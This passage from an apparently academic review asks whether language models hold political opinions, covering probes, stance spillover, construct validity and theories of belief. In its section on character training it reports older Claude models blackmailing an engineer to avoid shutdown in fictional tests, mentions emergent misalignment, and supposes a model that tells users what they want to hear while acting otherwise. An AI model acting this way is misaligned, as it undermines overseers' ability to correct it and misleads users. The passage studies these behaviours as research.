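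Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and $h\cdot\hat{w}$ is how far the activations extend along it. If the model's default lean depended on this direction, removing it should make the answers neutral. Tam's results were mixed. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a dull biographical sentence, but it continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and its answer on repealing Obamacare still leaned left.

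Tam suggests that later layers may restore the missing information, that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that the lean may be spread throughout the model. If the last explanation is right, the probe found how Llama represents the two parties, but Llama's own lean is somewhere else. A few example sentences aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Stances that move together

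Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* that training a model on one political topic also changes its stance on others, which suggests that it doesn't store a separate answer to every political question. They trained left-wing and right-wing versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each version on a single topic (crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science). Right-wing training on crime moved Llama 3.1 8B's stance on the other five topics by about 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on gender moved the others by about 0.50.

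The researchers then looked for the individual neurons responsible, where a neuron is a single unit inside a layer, with one activation per token. For each topic, they selected the roughly 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between the left-wing and right-wing versions. Most of these neurons were the same for all six topics, and the researchers called them general political neurons. Almost no neuron would have appeared in all six selections if the selections had been unrelated. But neurons that change a lot under any kind of training would also appear in all six, even if they had nothing to do with politics.

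Zhang and colleagues tested what the neurons do by copying the neurons' activations from a right-wing version of the model into the original as it generated text. Copying the activations of the general neurons moved the original model's answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of neurons specific to one topic mostly affected answers on that topic.

The researchers also froze the general neurons so that training could not change them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average spillover to other topics from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce it. This is their most convincing result because it includes a control. But two-thirds of the spillover remained, so the name "political neurons" overstates their role.

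The way they measured stances is also a problem. The prompt told the models to write from "a leaning perspective" and to convey it subtly, but didn't say which way to lean. The results therefore show which slant a model chooses when asked for one, not its default stance. Comparisons between versions of the same model are still informative, because every version received the same prompt.

The spillover is good evidence that political stances are connected inside these models, as they would be if each model had a general lean. But it would also occur if the right-wing answers on crime led the model to imitate the kind of person who gives such answers. The experiments on political plasticity showed that some models can predict what such a person would think about other topics.

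### Does a model in a role represent its claims as true?

A persona prompt can move a model most of the way across the Political Compass. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a role changes only what a model says or also what it represents as true. They used 15 historical roles (ten real people and five general types) because people in the past believed many things we now know to be false. Charles Darwin, for example, would probably have agreed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

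For each role, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. If a model playing Darwin represented the aether as real, the score for a statement that the aether exists should rise towards 1.

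The researchers gave the models their roles in several ways. The simplest were a detailed prompt and a set of biographical questions and answers placed before the conversation. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character for each role. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer the character's answers to its own, then on the character's reflections about itself.

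They compared these roles with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, also makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

Each behavioural test began with a false claim that the model appeared to have just made. In one test, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

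| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row is not directly comparable with the others because it uses different statements. Its truth score is for false statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them.

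Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning made the models play characters convincingly but changed little inside them. When prompted, the model gave the character's identity in every check, but the probe's readings barely moved towards "true". The fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim when challenged, while still speaking as the character.

However, the roles did have some effect. The fine-tuned models defended 14% of the false claims the character would have believed, but only 0.5% of those the character would have rejected. Character training had a stronger effect, and those models were also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern facts. The internal change was smaller in the other model, Qwen 3 8B, where the truth score rose by 0.09.

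Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Their results give some reason to suspect this. After ordinary fine-tuning, the period beliefs scored 0.43, up only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. That is well above typical falsehoods, even though the model wasn't playing a character at that point. The probe scores also only weakly predicted which individual claims a model would defend (a correlation of 0.21).

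### Political claims have no answer key

All of these statements were about matters of fact. There is an agreed answer on the aether, but not on whether the government should raise taxes, so nobody can label political judgements as true or false to train a probe. Playing a role might also change more inside the model when no known fact contradicts it.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) provide some evidence that something inside the model corresponds to a political stance. They trained probes for truth and for morality on uncontroversial examples, with no role in the prompt. They then applied the probes to contested claims while Llama 3.1 8B answered as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Across three kinds of probe, the median probability that a conservative moral position was acceptable was 3% to 21% in the liberal role and 67% to 97% in the conservative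 one.

The probes' output also shifted on factual claims, but they still classified many conservative factual claims as untrue in the conservative role. On ordinary facts and moral questions, the probes mostly stayed accurate in both roles. This fits the finding that a role leaves settled knowledge largely unchanged.

The two studies also read the model's activations at different points, which may account for part of the contrast. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of the statement. Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the end of the whole prompt, just before the model's answer, where they had found the largest effects of the role. The model may already be preparing its answer by then, so the probe could partly be detecting that. Reading both kinds of statement at both points would show how much the choice of point matters.

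Kozlowski and colleagues also measured whether words closer to "liberal" in Llama's activations were closer to "good". The correlation was 0.75 when the model was given a liberal role, about as strong but negative in a conservative role, and 0.02 with no role. Yet even without a role, the probes rated most liberal positions on contested issues as true or acceptable. Llama's default lean therefore seems to concern particular issues more than the liberal label. By contrast, many human partisans often feel more strongly about the two camps than about policy.

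### How deeply does training set a character?

If a default stance comes from post-training, it matters whether that training gives a model a general character or only changes its answers in situations like those it trained on. The best evidence concerns ethical behaviour, not politics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated their own misbehaviour on the test, even though giving advice is quite a different task.

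A model's earlier training can also affect what it learns from an example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended character before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. The same politically balanced answers might therefore teach one model to be fair to both sides and another to avoid arguments.

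The Claude models' results in the audits suggest that training does not always carry over to new situations. If this is also true of political training, a model could learn to be even-handed in chat but keep its old lean when it summarises the news or ranks job applicants. But narrow training can also spread much further than intended. Training Llama on answers about crime changed its stance on five other topics.

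## What would have to be shown before a score counts as a measure of opinion?

A score that changes at random can't measure anything stable, so reliability is necessary. But it is not enough, since a model that agrees with every statement will get the same score on a political questionnaire every time, whatever its politics.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to establish it, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Political opinions pose the same problem, and language models add another difficulty because psychologists designed nearly all of the methods for people.

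### Reliability comes first

Some models' answers to questions about values are too noisy for validity to be worth discussing. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from the surveys behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes according to their citizens' values. For each model and question, they compared the noise in the answers with the differences between models:

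$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{repeat}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{repeat}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers to one repeated prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, and $\sigma_{\text{models}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough data. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries.

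The ratio shows whether a question distinguishes between models, so a model can have a clear stance even when the ratio is high. Suppose all 12 models rate the acceptability of abortion between 8.8 and 9.2 out of 10, and each model's answers vary by about half a point. The ratio would be well above 1 because the models are so similar, but all of them would clearly be in favour.

A low ratio doesn't establish validity either, as Nguyen and Ahmad point out. Changes of tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11 units, but its answers were so secular that its score was above the top of the researchers' chart. The model may really favour extremely secular answers, or it may tend to choose certain numbers. Asking the same questions again would not show which.

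### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a test needs a theory of how the property it measures relates to other things. They called this theory a nomological network, and a test gains validity when the network's predictions come true.

Their example is an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. But the test might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also be upset. If the scores also match friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and barely correlate with career goals, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

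A language model's left-wing economic score should predict what the model writes about a wealth tax and which arguments it stresses when asked about the minimum wage. The score should have little connection with how often the model picks option A.

A theory of a model's political opinions can include the effects of context. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct implies what someone will do in a given situation, and whether a stable score is a good sign depends on the theory. A disposition to answer differently in different contexts could therefore be a valid construct. If the theory predicted a shift to the right when the asker is a conservative, a model that didn't shift would count against it. However, a score from one neutral prompt would capture only a small part of such a disposition. Cronbach and Meehl similarly note that people's scores can change if the instructions tell them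 to make a good impression on an employer, and that a large change limits what the score can show about their typical behaviour.

Correlations with other measures can also put rough bounds on a score's validity. Suppose a questionnaire score correlates at 0.4 with a model's general tendency to agree, which has nothing to do with its politics. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the score is irrelevant. If the score also correlates at 0.6 with the slant of the model's essays, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 36% for the share that reflects political stance, which would then be between 36% and 84%. The lower bound is tentative because the essays and the questionnaire might share some other influence.

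A similar argument applies to training. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork and coaching that only improves test results. If a developer trained a model to give centrist answers on the Political Compass but its essays stayed as left-wing as before, the questionnaire would have become a worse measure of the model's opinions. If the essays also became more centrist, the training would probably have changed the model's stance.

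The main difficulty with networks is that a failed prediction doesn't show what went wrong. When questionnaire scores didn't predict the models' errors in rating news articles, the scores may have been invalid, or there may have been no good reason to expect a connection.

### Agreement between different methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) puts reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. By this standard, asking a multiple-choice question in ten wordings mostly tests reliability, while comparing multiple-choice answers with essays comes closer to testing validity.

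They also wanted evidence that measures of different traits don't correlate too strongly. In a 1934 study they discuss, students rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may have depended more on how much the students liked each other than on either trait.

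To detect this, researchers need at least two traits and two methods. Suppose that we measure the economic and social stances of 50 models, once with multiple-choice questions and once with essays. In a simple model of the scores,

$$\text{score}=a\,T+b\,M+e$$

where $T$ is the stance on that trait, $M$ is the effect of the method and $e$ is random error. All of these are unrelated to each other, and $T$, $M$ and the scores have a variance of 1. Two scores for the same trait from different methods will correlate at $a^2$, and two scores for different traits from the same method at $b^2$. The reliability is $a^2+b^2$.

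The following correlations are invented. In the first table, $a^2$ is 0.7 and $b^2$ is 0.2, so the scores mostly reflect stance. The diagonal gives the reliabilities.

| Mostly stance | Economic, multiple choice | Social, multiple choice | Economic, essay | Social, essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, multiple choice | 0.9 | | | |
| Social, multiple choice | 0.2 | 0.9 | | |
| Economic, essay | **0.7** | 0.0 | 0.9 | |
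| Social, essay | 0.0 | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the second table the two values are swapped, so the scores mostly reflect the method.

| Mostly method | Economic, multiple choice | Social, multiple choice | Economic, essay | Social, essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, multiple choice | 0.9 | | | |
| Social, multiple choice | 0.7 | 0.9 | | |
| Economic, essay | **0.2** | 0.0 | 0.9 | |
| Social, essay | 0.0 | **0.2** | 0.7 | 0.9 |

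The reliabilities are the same in both tables, so repetition would not distinguish them, but the bold figures differ. In the first table, a model's economic answers predict its economic essays much better than its social answers. In the second, the economic answers predict the social answers better than the economic essays, which could happen if some models tend to agree with every statement and agreement counts as left-wing on most of them.

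Real political data would be harder to interpret, because a model that is left-wing on economics is usually liberal on social questions too. If the two stances correlate at $\rho$, then $a^2\rho$ is added to every correlation between different traits. With the values from the first table, the two multiple-choice scores would correlate at $0.2+0.7\rho$. This exceeds 0.7 once $\rho$ is above about 0.71, and the matrix would then seem to show a method effect even though the scores mostly reflect stance. To avoid this, researchers would need models whose economic and social stances differ, such as models deliberately trained in one area only.

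Existing studies mostly provide pieces of such a matrix. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used four methods, including political questionnaires, policy recommendations and a comparison of models' language with that of members of Congress. Most chatbots leaned left on all four. This is good evidence for a shared lean, but it doesn't establish that the model furthest left by one method is also furthest left by another.

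*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) has models vote and compares their votes with those of real parties. This ties the scores to actual politics, but a vote is still a choice from a short list, so it is probably closer to a questionnaire answer than to an essay.

### Does the stance cause the score?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. Researchers should therefore study how the property produces the answers. They rejected the idea that validity depends on a network of correlations.

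This standard is stricter. A score could fit well into a network because it tracks something else, such as the size of the model. The standard is also simpler in one respect, because researchers can intervene on a language model in ways they could not with a person. They can change the model's stance by some independent means and check that the score changes with it, then change something irrelevant and check that the score stays the same.

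The Political Compass does badly on the second check. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. The neutral datasets significantly changed the score in 26 of 32 cases, counting each axis separately, and the political ones in 24. Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and take the result as a reason to doubt the test.

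The comparison with reading is weak, though, because further training changes the model's parameters and may undo some of the post-training that produced the default stance. The model's stance might then really have changed, and the test would have correctly detected it. The comparison also counts significant changes regardless of their size or direction. Checking whether the models' essays shifted in the same direction as their scores would help show which explanation is right.

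The steering experiments come closer to the causal evidence Borsboom and colleagues want, since they changed a model's score by intervening on its activations. But they don't show whether the political direction causes the answers when the model isn't being steered.

### A questionnaire with a theory behind it

One response to these problems is to use a better questionnaire. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, drew on the political science view that an ideology is a set of stable, connected ideas, so they didn't count a model as biased if it agreed with both sides. They compared the Political Compass with political questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey whose development is much better documented.

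They used 89 statements in total and had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of each. With ten ways of asking, this gave 30 versions per statement. Eleven models answered each version three times, almost always in free text, and a classifier labelled the answers. For each side $d$, left or right, the researchers calculated

$$\text{Bias}_d=P(\text{agree})-P(\text{disagree}),\qquad \text{total bias}=\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}}-\text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

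A model that agrees with every left-wing statement and disagrees with every right-wing one scores −1. Subtracting one bias from the other cancels acquiescence, as in the fuel-tax example.

No model was clearly right-wing, and the instruction-tuned ones were generally left-leaning, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, especially GPT-3.5. The rank correlations between the two questionnaires were 0.60 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones. If there were no ties, 44 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order on both questionnaires for cultural questions, and 47 were for economic ones.

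This is reasonably good agreement, but it is limited evidence of validity. Both questionnaires used the same prompts and classifier, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method. The researchers also dropped about a third of the answers because the classifier was not confident about them. These were probably the vaguer answers, and leaving them out could make the models look more decided than they were. The instruction-tuned models had almost the same economic and cultural scores, so the study provides little evidence that the two scores measure different things.

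Faulborn and colleagues recommend questions with high construct validity, such as those from the World Values Survey. But political scientists developed these questions for people, so it would have to be shown separately that they measure the same thing in a language model.

### Does a questionnaire work the same way on models?

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same property in the same way in two populations. Psychologists usually check this with a factor model, which treats each answer as the result of an underlying trait:

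$$x=\nu+\lambda\,\eta+\varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the trait, $\lambda$ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\nu$ (the intercept) is the average answer when the trait is zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Full invariance requires these features of each question to be the same in both populations.

Suppose that political position is measured on a scale where zero is the centre and higher values are further left. People answer a question about raising taxes on a separate five-point scale, and their answers have an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. Models have the same loading but an intercept of 3.5, because they tend to agree more with everything. A model at the political centre will answer 3.5 on average, and a researcher who uses the human figures will place it at 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6 units left of centre.

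*Metric invariance* is a weaker condition that requires only the loadings to match. In this example, a researcher could still compare models with each other if they all had the same intercept, but the comparison with the average voter would be wrong.

The evidence from personality tests is discouraging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study in which three models took an inventory of the five main personality traits. The models agreed with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the scale, and their answers did not group into the five traits. Some of the scales still had high internal consistency, meaning that a model's answers within each scale were closely related, so a researcher who checked only internal consistency would have missed the problem. *Challenging the Validity of Personality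 Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that factor loadings, which measure how strongly each question is related to a trait, were very different from human ones.

These failures undermine claims such as "this model is more extraverted than the average adult", and a claim that a model is to the left of the average voter needs the same kind of support. They don't prove that models have no personality, let alone that they have no political stances. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have it at all.

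### What is the population?

To estimate a loading, researchers need many respondents who differ from each other. A language model is arguably one respondent that answers under many prompts. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) points out that even when the respondents are people, a factor model of intelligence describes differences between them. It can explain why Einstein scored higher than someone else, but not how he produced his answers. The paper cites simulations in which the structure of answers over time differed from person to person, yet a simple model fitted the differences between people very well.

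Researchers have tried several substitutes for a human population. In one approach, Libovický gave models the World Values Survey repeatedly and counted each conversation as one respondent. When Mistral wrote out its reasoning, its average answers differed from the American averages by 0.022, about as much as those of some Western countries differ from each other. But the correlations between its answers were at a distance of 1.62 from the American pattern, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

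Correlations across conversations are a poor test of whether a model holds stable opinions, so they don't establish that Mistral only looked American on the surface. If a model firmly favours both gay marriage and a wealth tax, its answers will vary only because of noise, and the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other. The correlation would be near zero even though the model held both positions. Human answers correlate because different people hold different positions.

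Mistral's answers correlated more strongly than people's did, so something must have varied between conversations, possibly the character the model adopted. Earlier answers may also have influenced later ones, because Libovický put all the questions in one conversation.

A second substitute is to have the model play many people. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) lets the persona or name vary between repeated runs. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gives a model a real person's answers to one questionnaire and has it complete a different one as that person. These methods can show whether a model can reproduce how people's answers go together. They are less useful for measuring the model's default stance, because each persona replaces it.

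The third option is to compare many models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) collected answers from 50 models to 45 questionnaires and dropped questions on which all the remaining models gave the same answer. It had to drop them because an answer that never varies can't correlate with anything, but in a political study this would remove the statements on which models agree most. Models also share architectures and training data, so the 50 models are not independent respondents.

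The differences between models' scores may have little to do with politics either. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that standard factor models of ability test scores often extract a general factor that mostly reflects model size. Kearns proposes modelling the effect of size explicitly so that the remaining factors can represent separate abilities. Larger models leaned libertarian-left more consistently in Debevc and colleagues' study, so a factor that looks like ideology might also partly reflect size.

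For many purposes, it may be best to test one model on many statements rather than compare many respondents. A researcher could ask a single model about 200 policies and check whether it supports the same ones in multiple choice as in essays. The result would not depend on how other models or people differ. It would help show whether the model has stances at all, though not how far left it is compared with voters.

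### Results that would count for or against a stable opinion

Many tests for people don't meet these standards either. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because researchers rarely quantify it. It would be unfair to dismiss every result about models for failing standards that researchers have never applied to most human questionnaires. But researchers have independent reasons to think that people have political opinions, while whether language models have them is still in dispute.

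The requirements below apply to one model and one statement or group of related statements. The researcher has to make the predictions in advance.

| Requirement | Test | Result for a stable opinion | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Ask the same question many times without memory | The model nearly always takes the same side | The answers split about evenly, even when the proposal becomes much milder or more extreme |
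| Equivalent forms | Paraphrase the statement, reverse it and reorder the options | The model keeps its side, so it rejects the reversed statement if it accepted the original | The model accepts both the statement and its reverse, or follows the position of an option |
| Method independence | Compare multiple-choice answers with essays on the same policies | The model favours mostly the same policies in both | Answers on unrelated policies match within each method, but answers on the same policy don't match across methods |
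| Prediction of behaviour | Use the score to predict the model's choices in a new task | The score predicts them better than the model's size or tendency to agree does | The score adds nothing, even in tasks where the stance should clearly matter |
| Invariance across askers | Keep the question fixed and change who is asking | The model takes the same side for everyone | The side changes with the asker; if it follows the asker's politics on new statements too, this supports a conditional disposition |

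## On which theories of belief does a language model hold an opinion?

Two people could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it has opinions, because they have different views of what an opinion is. Philosophers mostly discuss what it takes to have a belief, and we can treat a political opinion as a belief about what should be done.

A single case shows most of the differences between their theories. Suppose a model supports a wealth tax when the prompt contains no information about the asker, but opposes it when the asker claims to be a conservative Republican. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested behaved much like this. Suppose also that this happens every time, so neither chance nor wording explains the change. Does the model have an opinion on the wealth tax?

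### What would hold the opinion?

The answer depends partly on what "the model" refers to. Both askers' conversations use the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. If the weights hold the opinion, they hold either two contradictory opinions or a single conditional one. If each conversation has its own opinion-holder, one supports the tax, the other opposes it, and neither is inconsistent. If the opinion belongs to a character the model presents, it matters whether both askers met the same character.

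Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the underlying model has no beliefs of its own. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot that keeps no hidden notes only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the response, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that a chatbot likewise never commits to a single character. Many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

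Janus (2022), a pseudonymous writer, described language models as simulators. On this view, a model can produce one character who supports a wealth tax and another who opposes it, without holding either opinion itself.

Regenerating the answer also tests how well the comparison fits political stances. If a stance were like the object in twenty questions, it would often change from one regeneration to the next. But the Claude models that Vasilyev tested almost never changed sides when the prompt stayed the same. This doesn't refute the role-play view, because perhaps nearly all the characters compatible with the prompt leaned the same way. It does suggest that post-training leaves a stance much less open than the game leaves the object.

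Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) similarly describes such models as starting with no commitment to any set of beliefs, with the context narrowing down the beliefs of a hypothetical author. Röttger and colleagues point out that post-training gives a model default positions, which makes it meaningful to ask what those positions are. They suggest that the models they tested fall somewhere between playing an endless range of characters and having one stable persona, since only some of the models' answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded.

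Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose an explanation for the default. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute beliefs to a character in a novel. On their account, training on a response shifts the Assistant toward the sort of character who would give it. This would explain why training a model on right-wing answers about crime also moved its stance on other topics.

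On this account, the Assistant may simply have been tactful with the conservative in the wealth-tax case, or the prompt may have moved the model towards another character. Marks and colleagues describe research that found an "Assistant Axis" in models' activations, which tracks how closely a model keeps to the Assistant character. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, caused models to drift away from that character. Researchers could check whether a conservative asker has the same effect.

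If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know the boiling point. Similarly, when GPT-3.5 changes sides as the wording of a question changes between "thoughts" and "view", this could be a flaw in how the model portrays the Assistant rather than a fact about the Assistant's opinions.

Marks and colleagues would rather train an assistant to say that it can't reveal its instructions than to say that it doesn't know them, because rewarding a false statement could make the character more willing to lie. The same reasoning applies to political neutrality. If the model represents the Assistant as having political opinions, training it to deny them could teach it that the Assistant is dishonest. Training it to decline to share them would avoid this.

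It is disputed whether the Assistant is more than one role among many. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses Lindsey's argument that a model playing the Assistant is in much the same position as one playing John F. Kennedy, and replies that the Assistant works far better as a model's idea of itself. A model that took itself to be Kennedy could notice evidence against this, such as its knowledge of all the common programming languages, whereas a model that took itself to be the Assistant would expect users and files that really are there. This is a good reason to treat the Assistant as special, but it is little evidence about the Assistant's politics. Nothing in a user's files shows whether the Assistant favours a wealth tax, so a left-wing Assistant and a right-wing one would fit the evidence equally well.

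Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, locates the interlocutor in the conversation instead. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises Chalmers's argument. The interlocutor can't be the weights, which are only numbers and compute nothing by themselves. It can't be a particular machine, because providers spread a conversation over many machines. It can't be a continuing copy of one model either, since a provider can switch models partway through without the interlocutor seeming to disappear. This leaves the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation history from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is just as real when it runs on several servers.

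If Chalmers is right, the two askers talked to two interlocutors with different opinions, so there is no contradiction to explain. But a user could ask about the tax, mention being a Republican and ask again in the same conversation. A single interlocutor would then have changed sides without hearing a new argument.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is a lasting interlocutor, since different data centres may process successive replies and only a transcript connects them. A new doctor with detailed notes is still not the same person as the old one. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of a model have identical dispositions, which two doctors do not. They also argue that the user and the model simulate the character together, as players do in Dungeons and Dragons, so the character isn't inside the model. If they are right,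 a stance that changes with the user would be unsurprising, because the user helps to produce the character that holds it. Removing every trace of the user from a prompt to find the model's real opinion would also be a mistake.

*Fictionalism about Personas* defends a more deflationary view, that the characters are fictional. On this view, the Assistant favours a wealth tax only in the sense that Sherlock Holmes plays the violin.

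### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists hold that believing something consists in being disposed to behave, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss several versions in *AI Wellbeing*. According to Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and he treats a being with only some of the usual dispositions as a borderline case of a believer.

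We expect someone who supports a wealth tax to say so when asked, argue for it, vote for candidates who propose it, and perhaps feel pleased when it becomes law. Our model says it supports the tax, but only to some people. It may also write favourably about the tax when nobody asks for its opinion, as models often do on issues they favour. We don't know whether it feels anything. On Schwitzgebel's theory, the model is therefore at best an in-between case for now, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it supports the tax.

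In an in-between case, a model has some of the dispositions that normally go together but lacks others, so it would be misleading to say either that it supports a wealth tax or that it doesn't. This differs from being half convinced, because a person who is 50% confident that a wealth tax would work may have a definite state of mind.

A person can also lack part of the pattern. A dinner guest might tell a conservative host that they oppose a tax and still vote for it the next day. We would say the guest supports the tax, because their vote and private thoughts outweigh one polite remark. A chatbot that can only talk has much less behaviour outside the conversation to weigh against what it told a conservative user, so the same inconsistency is stronger evidence that it doesn't hold the opinion.

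The dinner guest example also shows why Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. If the guest supports the tax but wants to be liked, we would expect them to oppose it in conversation. We therefore need some idea of what the model wants before we can tell what its answer shows about its beliefs.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that, to avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, he also required the attribution to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

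Suppose that 100 people ask our model about the wealth tax. Twenty say they are progressive Democrats, twenty say they are conservative Republicans, and sixty say nothing about themselves. The model supports the tax to everyone except the Republicans. We could interpret this in at least three ways:

| Attribution | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| It supports the tax and always says so | 80 of 100 |
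| It supports the tax but likes to agree with people whose politics it knows | 100 of 100 |
| It has no view, likes to agree with people, and assumes that anyone unidentified is left-wing | 100 of 100 |

More evidence about behaviour can help distinguish between the bottom two attributions. In Törnberg and Schimmel's small test, presenting the asker as a retiree barely weakened the lean, which counts against the last attribution. An interpretationist therefore has some reason to credit most of the models in their study with both a left-leaning view and a wish to agree.

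Inferring beliefs from behavior is less secure for language models than for animals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we usually know roughly what an animal wants, such as food or safety, so we can infer its beliefs from what it does. We are unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with context, and a model that only talks takes no other actions that could show it doesn't mean what it said.

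Smith and colleagues suggest that models which act as agents may give better evidence. For example, a model could tell a conservative user that it opposes the wealth tax and then, while working alone, consistently recommend funding for campaigns that support the tax. The best interpretation would be that it had told the user what they wanted to hear. Even so, several attributions of opinion may predict a system's behaviour equally well, and Smith and colleagues accept that there may be no further fact about which is correct.

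Many philosophers doubt that a system has beliefs just because it can be interpreted as having them. According to Congdon, Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining a quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define a belief, without claiming that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them. Our model clearly has a quasi-belief about the wealth tax in each conversation.

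Congdon objects that quasi-belief is not a very useful concept if one prompt, such as an instruction to play a villain, can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. He thinks a prediction that depends so heavily on context is not a psychological state. This is a fair criticism of reading much into a single answer, but it applies less well to stances that stay the same when the context changes. Five of Timoneda's six systems gave every user the same position on climate change, and a description of those systems that left this out would predict their answers less well.

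### Representationalism

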